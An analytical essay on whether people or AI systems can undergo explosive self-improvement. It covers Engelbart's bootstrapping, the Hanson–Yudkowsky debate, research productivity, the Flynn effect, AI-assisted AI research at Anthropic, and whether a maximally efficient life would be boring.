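In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force, Engelbart argued that people probably weren't held back by a lack of intelligence. Someone with all our inborn abilities but none of our culture couldn't drive through traffic or request a library book. Culture gives people artefacts, language, methods, and training in using them. Engelbart treated a trained person and these aids as a single system, and expected an improvement in one part to lead to improvements in others. He saw no reason why thinking shouldn't improve as much as travel had since the days of horses and sailing boats.

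Engelbart imagined an architect designing a building on a screen while a computer, which he called the "clerk", calculated that one window would dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. He also imagined a program that could review a record of someone's work and identify the steps that had contributed most and least. Yudkowsky and Arnold later tried to do much the same kind of review by introspection.

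Engelbart's strategy was to go for the quickest gains first and use them to pursue the next ones. He recommended starting with computer programmers. Their work was already in a form that computers could handle, and it was easy to check, because a program either works or doesn't. The research also required a lot of programming. He wrote that the researchers "are developing better tools for a class to which they themselves belong", so a tool that helped programmers would also help the team make its next tool.

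Writing programs that help people write programs could therefore do for people what designing machines does in Good's argument.

Engelbart's team built much of what he had described. In 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse they had seen, along with hypertext, shared editing and video conferencing. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he considered his most important achievement to be the strategy of using each improvement to make the next one.

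### Why Engelbart's team did not take off

In November 2008, Hanson asked readers of his blog to imagine a company that planned to improve a set of tools, use them to improve each other, and more or less take over the world. He said the closest attempt he knew of was Engelbart's. Engelbart saw early that computer tools help people make better computer tools, and he led a skilled team for years. He never claimed that his team might take over the world, but Hanson asked what odds of that would have been reasonable at the time. If such favourable conditions produced no burst of growth, we should be cautious about predicting one elsewhere.

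Yudkowsky replied that too little of the gain went back into making further gains. Suppose Engelbart thought that a word processor would make writers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated by a factor of ten how much of their effort goes into dealing with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2 per cent, because the computer wouldn't help writers find good arguments. He compared this to using a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, to speed up the compiler itself. In his example, the first round makes the compiler 20 per cent faster, but later rounds add so little that the total gain never passes 25 per cent.

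Hanson doubted that modern office workers were only about 10 per cent more productive than those of 1950, particularly at creating computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that he meant only improvements that people could reinvest. He said things might have gone differently if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

The 10 per cent figure was a guess, and it looks far too low for some of the most important work, such as laying out a modern processor, which nobody could do with pencil and paper. Yudkowsky's other argument, that a small team gets nearly all its technology from outside, is stronger. If a team creates 1 per cent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 per cent more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5 per cent. Engelbart's team, for example, used chips made by others, and a better text editor did little to help the chipmakers.

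One reader objected that Engelbart's plan had more or less succeeded, though not in his laboratory. Engineers needed the latest processors to design the next ones, and the internet had let people all over the world share ideas within hours. The reader suggested that perhaps humanity as a whole was already fooming. Yudkowsky agreed that people were fooming compared with the rest of the biosphere, but wanted to keep the word for something that grows very fast compared with the observer. Another reader pointed out that anyone who was part of such growth would then always see the foom as still some way ahead.

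Both sides can be right, because a loop may be too weak to sustain itself within one team and still compound across an industry. Engelbart's team couldn't make chips, train enough programmers or persuade millions of people to buy computers, but the industry did all three. Yet Knowledge Federation's *The Incredible History of Doug Engelbart* reports that he answered "3.6%", half joking, when someone asked him in 2010 how many of his ideas people had implemented.

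### How culture compounds

Culture can grow in the same way without any change in people's brains. Newton and Leibniz needed years to invent calculus, but a student can now learn it in months and start from there. Once one person makes a discovery, everyone can use it. By contrast, anyone who wants S.F.'s skill at remembering digits has to practise for about as long as he did.

In a larger group, somebody is more likely to discover something, and a skill is less likely to be lost with the last person who knows it. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in 2013 with a computer game in which groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people copied and improved designs for a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net. The larger groups improved their designs more and were better at keeping the net from deteriorating.

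For most of history, better technology led to more people because it allowed them to grow more food. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer showed that if each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and population rises to whatever level technology can feed, then the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. This is the p = 2 case of the growth equation, in which population reaches infinity at a finite date.

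The historical figures roughly fit until the middle of the twentieth century. The world's population took about 250 years to double from half a billion to a billion, which it reached around 1804. It reached two billion about 123 years later, and four billion 47 years after that. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to population estimates going back two thousand years, and found that it went to infinity on 13 November 2026.

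When that day passed, about 8.3 billion people were alive. Annual population growth had peaked at just over 2 per cent in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent, because richer people chose to have fewer children. Technology kept improving, but it no longer led to more people, which broke the feedback loop.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas separated peoples who had similar technology. By 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology, with the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. His theory predicts this order, but there are only a few cases, and the regions also differed in their native crops and animals.

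Growth may not have accelerated as smoothly as Kremer's model implies. Hanson argued in 2000 that the record looks more like a series of exponentials, with the human economy doubling about every 250,000 years under foraging, every thousand years under farming, and every fifteen years under industry. Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that estimates of ancient populations are too poor to decide between these accounts. On either account, growth sped up enormously while brains stayed much the same, so the brain that Yudkowsky calls "untouched" did not prevent a long period of faster-than-exponential growth. But that growth took thousands of years and required more and more brains.

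### More researchers for the same growth

Since population growth slowed, rich countries have kept adding researchers by moving people into research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured how much growth each researcher produces. It divided the growth rate of US productivity by the effective number of researchers, estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold while growth slowed somewhat, so growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41.

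They found the same trend in narrower fields. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law, but the number of researchers needed to keep up that pace grew more than 18-fold. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and it fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms they examined.

By these figures, transistor density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers needed doubled about four times, so p for chips is roughly 0.8. This estimate already includes any help engineers got from faster computers. With a fixed number of researchers, density would have grown only about as fast as t⁵. The industry achieved exponential growth by hiring more researchers, but a person improving their own mind can't add copies of themselves.

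People also have to learn what others have discovered before they can add to it. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors were getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams. Growing knowledge gives each person more to build on, but it doesn't let them learn it faster.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this account. Using 46 years of data on American firms, they found that patents per unit of research spending had risen. An earlier version of the paper also found little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents. But firms' growth, after allowing for their patents, had fallen. If patents are a good measure of ideas, something between invention and sales is slowing growth. However, a patent can cover a small step or a large one, and for a foom,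 the size of the improvement matters more than the number of ideas.

*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that people also get better at finding ideas, and that over the long run this has usually outpaced the rising difficulty, since growth has sped up. That is a fair reading of the past ten thousand years, but much of the improvement came from adding people, which no individual can do.

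### The rise and partial fall of IQ scores

Growth in knowledge does not show whether people became more intelligent. In the 1980s James Flynn showed that each generation in many countries had done better on IQ tests than the one before, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) combined results from nearly four million people in 31 countries and found an average gain of about 2.8 points a decade between 1909 and 2013. Scores rose by about 4.1 points a decade on tests of fluid intelligence and about 2.1 on tests of learned knowledge.

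Genes can't change that quickly, so the gains must have come mostly from people's surroundings. Researchers have suggested causes such as better nutrition, less disease, smaller families, more schooling, and daily life that demands more abstract thinking. William Dickens and Flynn proposed in 2001 that gains also lead to further gains, because people who think slightly better seek out more demanding company and work, and make life more demanding for everyone around them. A small outside improvement could raise scores a good deal this way without making them rise indefinitely.

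Flynn doubted that intelligence had risen as much as the scores. Young Dutch men had gained about 20 points in thirty years. A real gain of that size should have produced far more geniuses, but nobody had noticed an increase. Part of the rise in scores may come from familiarity with the kinds of puzzle the tests use.

Pietschnig and Voracek found that gains had slowed in recent decades, and in some countries scores have fallen. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that Norwegian men's scores on military service tests rose among those born up to the mid-1970s and then declined. The same pattern appeared when they compared brothers, so changes in which families had children weren't the main cause. In the United States, Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues (2023) analysed online tests that about 394,000 adults took between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for verbal reasoning, visual puzzles and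 number series, but rose for mentally rotating objects.

The Flynn effect is probably the largest recorded rise in test scores across whole populations, and it did not speed up as scores improved. If more intelligent generations were better at raising intelligence, later gains should have been larger.

### What human limits say about machines

Some critics of AI foom argue from people to machines. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2013), pointed out that people with high IQs don't become more intelligent over time, even when they spend their careers studying intelligence. "If they can't do it, who can?" he asked. He also argued that all real self-reinforcing processes eventually level off.

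François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued more broadly in a 2017 essay, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than itself. In his own summary, reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he added that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation and that people's surroundings now limit them more than their brains do. In an AI Podcast interview, *François Chollet*, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real but expected it not to explode, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

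Hanson pointed out that groups of people have repeatedly found new things to improve, such as farming methods and ways to organise work, and that each discovery made others possible. Yet the overall growth rate has seldom changed. He therefore questioned why changes to a mind's design should count as a special kind of recursion. *AI self-improvement is possible* also attributes to him the view that an AI would level off, since neither people nor institutions have become ultra-intelligent by improving themselves.

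Chollet's count of billions of brains is weaker evidence than it looks. In 1900 someone could have said that billions of people had lived and none had flown an aeroplane, but few had tried and none had a light enough engine. Likewise, nobody had a programmable electronic computer until the 1940s, and the people who build AI today work in large teams. Self-improvement could also level off and still be a foom if it did so far above the human level, as one of Caplan's readers replied.

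Many of the obstacles people face don't apply to programs. A person can't inspect or rewrite the rules by which their brain learns, but programmers can change an AI's learning algorithm and train it again. Each London taxi driver has to spend thousands of hours memorising the same streets, but once one copy of a program has learned them, every copy can have them. Testing a small change might take a person 1,130 days, but 1,130 copies of a program could do it in one day, half with the change and half without. If a change does damage, programmers can restore a saved version.

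Computers are also fast. *AI self-improvement is possible* notes that a signal takes about half a millisecond to cross a synapse, the junction between two neurons, and that a transistor can switch more than ten million times as quickly. An AI wouldn't be ten million times faster at research, because a single thought takes an enormous number of operations and some experiments take time in the physical world. But sleep and practice set a minimum time for each round of human self-improvement, and an AI doesn't have that limit.

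The same essay argues that human development already demonstrates self-improvement. Children start out less capable than many young animals, have unusually long childhoods and end up far more capable. The essay supposes that this happens because simple systems in the brain build better ones. A reader replied that human babies are born with unfinished brains because a larger head would endanger the mother, which could explain much of the slow start. Even if the essay is right, children stop at adult human intelligence, so their development doesn't show that improvement continues beyond it.

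A program that can edit itself won't necessarily foom. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, which solved problems using rules of thumb and could revise those rules, including the rules for revising rules. For example, it began with a rule to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating nearly extreme ones. It beat human players in a tournament of a space-battle game, but its improvements led to too few further improvements, and it stalled even with Lenat's help. Programmers can also edit a modern AI's billions of numerical settings, but they don't understand what most of them do, so much of the search for improvements is still trial and error.

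The absence of human fooms is therefore only weak evidence against an AI foom, because it mostly reflects slow trials, fixed learning rules and skills that people can't copy. But diminishing returns and outside bottlenecks affect machines too, and the history of chips shows that they can be severe. Likewise, if a program did foom by copying and rewriting itself, that would be little reason to expect a person to do it by practice.

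### AI research that AI helps with

By late 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work of developing AI, but people still directed it. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude, the company's model, had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems in May. Anthropic said it had not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor without help.

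Anthropic tests each new model on the same task, speeding up the code that trains a small AI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked models to suggest a next step, without showing them what happened afterwards. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people chose badly, these results show that the models improved, but not that they have better judgement than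 researchers.

In September Anthropic published a broader estimate, that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) adds that the figure was for August and had been under 1 per cent in February. Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of the measured work entirely by itself. The estimate covered hundreds of types of task, and Claude models rated how automated each one was, so errors in their judgement could affect the result.

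If the 26 per cent of the work that Claude led had taken no time, and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the rest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

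Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, reached a higher figure for individual researchers. Anthropic's staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024, and Kwa calculated that this made each researcher more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, a company whose researchers are twice as productive may not progress twice as fast, because experiments also need computing power.

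As with people, the important question is whether each round of improvement makes the next one faster. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that a larger gain in one generation of AI doesn't necessarily make the next arrive sooner, and that limited computing power and the increasing resources needed to check results could slow the process. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, considers checking the main obstacle. He told Der Spiegel, in Schlak's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026), that a system that can't tell whether its last change helped may stall after a single loop. Jeff Clune, who co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, was more optimistic. In July 2026 he put the chance of achieving it at about 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within five.

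## Whether a maximally efficient life would be a good one

The last of the four objections to D_Malik's post was that a maximally efficient life would be extremely boring, and that people should aim for the most efficient fun instead. Limited plasticity or an endless search for strategies could make a human foom impossible, but boredom would only make it undesirable.

Boredom can still limit self-improvement, because people tend to quit routines that make them miserable. Suppose a gruelling routine raises someone's ability by 10 per cent a year, continuously compounded, and a pleasant one by 8 per cent. Five years of the gruelling routine would make them 1.65 times as able as when they started, while twenty years of the pleasant one would make them almost five times as able. A self-improver also gets little early encouragement, since explosive growth and ordinary progress look much alike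 for the first few years.

D_Malik's ideal person has no akrasia and so would never quit, but anyone who wants to become that person has to start with ordinary willpower.

### Readers who had tried constant effort

Some readers recognised the life D_Malik described, in which people never sit down and can ignore pain at will. One thought it sounded "absolutely miserable", despite being closer to it than most people they knew. This reader saw their obsessive work as a flaw, and kept telling friends and family they would take a break, then putting it off. They were writing at six in the morning, before cycling across a city in near-freezing weather, working twelve hours on a hospital placement and going for a swim. They had often noticed that constant near-exhaustion was inefficient, and that they would direct their effort better after a rest.

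Another reader's spouse had tried to live this way years earlier and still half idealised it. She ignored pain to her own detriment, was often unhappy, and was getting professional help. The reader warned that however motivated people are, their muscles and brains eventually can't keep going.

A third reader reported some success. They had persuaded themselves that most of what people call hot or cold does no damage, and said they could now use their bare hands where others would need something clumsier. They also claimed to have overcome a shellfish allergy by learning how much discomfort was safe, which is dangerous to copy because allergic reactions can kill. Another participant advised distinguishing pain, which signals damage, from the discomfort of unfamiliar effort.

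A few comments can't show how often constant effort makes people unhappy. But the hospital worker's point about exhaustion matters even to someone who cares only about results, and research on experts gives it some support. In 1993 Anders Ericsson, who had earlier studied S.F.'s memory for digits, reported with two colleagues that the best violin students at a Berlin academy practised alone for about three and a half hours a day and slept more than students training to be music teachers.

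### Flow

Only one person replied to the objection about boredom, pointing out that flow is often fun and is also the most efficient way to work on many types of problem. Flow is the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's name for complete absorption in an activity. Asakawa (2004) describes it as a state in which people feel cognitively efficient, deeply involved and highly motivated, and greatly enjoy themselves. People enter it only when they think their skill matches the challenge.

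In *Flow*, Csikszentmihalyi explains why seeking flow leads people to improve. A boy called Alex takes up tennis. At first, just getting the ball over the net is hard enough to absorb him. As he improves, this becomes boring, and he needs something harder to get back into flow, such as a slightly better opponent. If he meets a much better player, he becomes anxious and has to improve. Either way, he ends up playing harder tennis because he wants to enjoy himself again.

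If self-improvement worked like this, it could be fun at every stage. Flow is also common at work, so a busy life needn't be dull. Csikszentmihalyi reports that working people experience flow about four times as often on the job as when watching television, adjusting for the time they spend on each.

But his account also supports parts of the objection. Alex could also escape boredom by giving up tennis. Csikszentmihalyi says that Alex enjoys flow as much when he is a beginner as when he is better, so wanting more flow gives him no reason to improve as fast as possible.

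Judging everything by its usefulness can also prevent flow. Csikszentmihalyi describes self-centred people for whom a flower isn't worth a second look unless they can use it. Their attention is so tied to their existing goals that they struggle to lose themselves in anything or to discover new ones. Someone who kept asking whether each activity was the best use of their time would have a similar problem.

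People may even have to give up an efficient arrangement to have enough challenges. Csikszentmihalyi quotes an account of a people in the Shushwap region of British Columbia, who lived in permanent villages surrounded by plentiful salmon, game and edible roots. Every 25 to 30 years, the elders decided that life had become too predictable and moved the whole village to another part of the region, where everyone had to learn new streams and game trails. The move also gave the old area time to recover, so it wasn't entirely a sacrifice.

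The claim that flow is efficient has moderate support. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationship between flow states and performance*, Harris, Allen and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies of sports and games and found a correlation of 0.31 between flow and performance. This means differences in one account for about a tenth of the differences in the other. Flow may be a cause of good performance, a result of it, or both.

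Some evidence supports the second explanation. In *The link between flow and performance is moderated by task experience* (2021), 18 people each played a driving game 40 times. The amount of flow they reported depended far more on whether they did better than expected than on how well they did. Expectations rise with skill, so experts may find it no easier than beginners to exceed them.

Performing well is also different from learning quickly. Ericsson's violinists rated practising alone as one of their most useful and most effortful activities, but not as especially enjoyable. A self-improver who did only what produced flow might therefore avoid some of the most useful practice.

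### Job seekers who wanted the best

Trying to get the best of everything might make people unhappy even when it works. In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) looked for this effect in 548 students from 11 colleges and universities, most of them final-year undergraduates. They surveyed the students before, during and towards the end of their job search, between November 2001 and May 2002.

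At the start, they rated how well 11 statements described them. One was about checking other radio stations even when they were fairly happy with what was playing. The researchers called the higher-scoring half maximizers and the lower-scoring half satisficers, after Simon's term for people who settle for "good enough". These were their average results, with everything except salary on a scale from 1 to 9:

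| Measure | Maximizers | Satisficers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the job they accepted | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Negative feelings early in the search | 5.54 | 4.81 |
| Negative feelings at the end | 4.50 | 3.91 |
| Fantasising about quite different jobs | 5.17 | 4.02 |

The maximizers earned 20 per cent more, and they still earned more after the researchers allowed for grades, subject and university rank. Yet they were less satisfied, even than satisficers on the same pay. Those who fantasised about other jobs or wished they had pursued more options were the least satisfied, which largely accounted for the difference.

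The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, and both groups were fairly satisfied. Only about 125 students had accepted jobs and provided the data for these comparisons. They also rated their jobs before starting them, so the study can't show whether maximizers were less happy at work. A higher salary also doesn't necessarily mean a better job. *Maximizers versus satisficers* suggests that maximizers may focus on salary because it is easy to compare, and neglect other things that would make them happy.

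Critics have also challenged the questionnaire. Schwartz, Ward and colleagues, who devised it, found in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (2002) that in seven groups of people, those with high scores tended to be less happy and more prone to regret and depression. But one of the questionnaire's statements is about having a hard time finding clothes you really love. People who agree with it may be hard to please without having especially high standards, so they might be expected to be less pleased with their jobs too. The job seekers' answers to different statements were only moderately consistent, which suggests that the statements don't all measure the same thing.

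*Are maximizers really unhappy* tested this criticism with a new questionnaire that measured the desire for the best more directly. People who scored high on it were no less satisfied with their lives. High standards may therefore do little harm by themselves, and the unhappiness may come from endless comparison and regret. A self-improver can avoid much of that by deciding in advance when to stop looking, which would also save time otherwise spent regretting reasonable choices.

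### What a single aim crowds out

A life could be enjoyable and still have something wrong with it. In *Moral Saints*, Susan Wolf (1982) imagines a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. Someone who spends all their time feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve their backhand. Nobody needs any one of these activities to live well, but Wolf thinks a life without any such activities seems "strangely barren".

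Wolf doesn't think the same is true of everyone who devotes themselves to a single pursuit. An Olympic swimmer or concert pianist may love one thing so much that they choose to give up others. The saint's desire to be good takes over all their other desires instead of competing with them. A saint can enjoy golf if it helps secure a donation, but can't pursue it for its own sake. Wolf sees similar problems in people who judge everything by its beauty or by their own interests.

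A self-improver who gives up tennis because they love mathematics and want to get better at it is like the pianist. One who wants to be efficient in everything is more like the saint, because they can apply that standard to meals, sleep and friends as well as work. They might see a friend because company restores their concentration, and stop seeing that friend if naps restored it better. Wolf argues that people can form only weak and rather peculiar attachments to things they are always ready to give up.

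Robert Adams (1984) replied in *Saints* that real saints are nothing like the people Wolf describes. St Francis was eccentric, Gandhi offended people by being very truthful, and saints more often have an exceptional capacity for joy than a melancholy temperament. This is a good answer to the charge that saints are dull. But one of Wolf's imagined saints is already happy, and gladly gives up a fishing trip whenever morality requires it. Wolf suspects that anyone who can do this so easily never really loved fishing.

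Greater efficiency could reduce how much different pursuits compete for time. Someone who learned the oboe in half the usual number of hours could spend the rest on tennis. But a person trying to foom as fast as possible would put every hour they saved into further self-improvement instead.

### Acting well as the aim of life

One reader of D_Malik's post, a Stoic for about two years, saw a similar ideal in Lawrence Becker's *A New Stoicism*, which updates the ancient philosophy to fit modern knowledge. Becker denies that happiness, in the sense of pleasure or contentment, is the final aim of life. He points out that even young children regularly give up pleasant feelings for other things, rather than just postponing them. A child might give a friend the last biscuit without expecting anything in return.

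Becker thinks the final aim is to exercise one's agency as well as possible, which he calls "getting it right". This means working out what each situation requires, given everything one cares about, and making one's projects fit together over a whole life. If he is correct, a life with little fun could still succeed, so boredom alone would not be a decisive reason against a human foom.

But Becker's view doesn't support constant self-improvement either. An ideal agent has many projects and must give each its proper place. If someone neglected their children to improve their memory, memorising more efficiently would not make that a good decision.

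Wolf might worry that Becker's ideal agent subordinates everything to a single aim, as her saint does. Becker would answer that the agent can value other things for their own sake, as long as pursuing them is compatible with acting well. That leaves more room for love and hobbies than valuing them only for what they produce. But an agent who checked every fishing trip against this standard might still enjoy fishing less than someone who went without checking.

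### Fun Theory

The commenter who raised the four objections wanted machines to take over people's work. Fun Theory, a series of essays Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 and 2009, had considered what people would do if that happened.

In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky imagines that machines do all the work while people play computer games. The games take effort, so people get programs to help them play. It would be simpler to make the games easier, and the process ends with everyone staring at a screen that says "YOU WIN". He would instead remove low-quality work to make way for high-quality work. He thinks people need, in the long run, goals that are good to pursue as well as good to achieve.

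Yudkowsky makes an exception for goals where the result matters far more than the pursuit. If someone had spent twenty rewarding years looking for a cure for cancer and aliens offered them one for $30, they should take it, because a single patient's suffering outweighs the fun of the search. By the same reasoning, a boring but efficient period of self-improvement could be worthwhile if it let someone prevent a disaster.

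Many of the principles in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun*, posted on 26 January 2009, would appeal to a self-improver. He argues that each person's life should keep improving, and that people should grow stronger and have new challenges. But he also argues that people should get smarter fast enough to make sense of their old experiences, but not so fast that they can't absorb their new intelligence. A very rapid foom might break this rule. His advice to change people's surroundings before trying to change their minds also favours better tools and work over mental self-modification.

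People want continual improvement partly because they get used to what they have. Psychologists call this the hedonic treadmill, and *Continuous Improvement* gives the example of a new sports car that no longer seems so wonderful after a month. Yudkowsky calculated that if people needed their lives to improve by 2 per cent every year, even a mind that could keep expanding might run out of atoms in the observable universe after about 28,000 years. An ordinary lifetime would require much less, since a life that improved by 2 per cent a year would be a little over three times as good after sixty years. People could get much of that from new skills, friendships and better tools, without learning any faster.

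### Efficient at what?

Efficiency means getting more of some result for the same time or effort, so it has no meaning until someone chooses the result. Driving to a shop is more efficient than walking for a person who needs milk, and less efficient for one who wants exercise.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay described enjoying an online game's world, then tiring of the repetitive parts and writing programs to play those for them. They realised that a much more efficient method counts as an invention in real life but as cheating in a game. The programs were good at collecting rewards, but the player no longer had much reason to play.

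So the commenter's choice between efficiency and fun was a choice between goals. If enjoyment is one of a person's goals, an extremely boring life is unlikely to be the most efficient one overall, because it serves that goal badly. The objection still applies to people who leave enjoyment out of their goals or mistake strain for efficiency. Juggling while reviewing flashcards, for example, is hard but probably a poor way to learn, because people can think about only one thing at a time.

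Even if enjoyment is one of the goals, trying to maximize it may reduce it. In 2003 Jonathan Schooler and colleagues reported that people who tried to feel as happy as possible while listening to Stravinsky ended up less happy than those who just listened. Someone who planned every hour for maximum fun might have the same problem.

Even a plan that aimed only at fun could involve decades of drudgery. Suppose a person has fifty years to divide between training, which they don't enjoy, and play, which they enjoy in proportion to their ability. Full-time training raises their ability at a compound rate of 10 per cent a year. To maximize their total enjoyment, they should train for forty years and play for the last ten, which gives them about eleven times as much enjoyment as playing for all fifty years. If they started this plan at twenty-five and died at sixty-five, they would never get to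 play.

If training improves a person's ability by 3 per cent a year, which is faster than most of the evidence on general ability supports, the best plan is to train for about seventeen years. That adds only about 10 per cent to their lifetime enjoyment. If the rate is below 2 per cent, they should never train.

But if training is half as enjoyable as play, the best plan at 3 per cent is to train for about thirty-three years, and the gain rises from 10 per cent to 48. The calculation ignores the hedonic treadmill, which would make all these gains smaller. Still, it suggests that for people who improve slowly, whether training is worthwhile can depend on how much they enjoy it.
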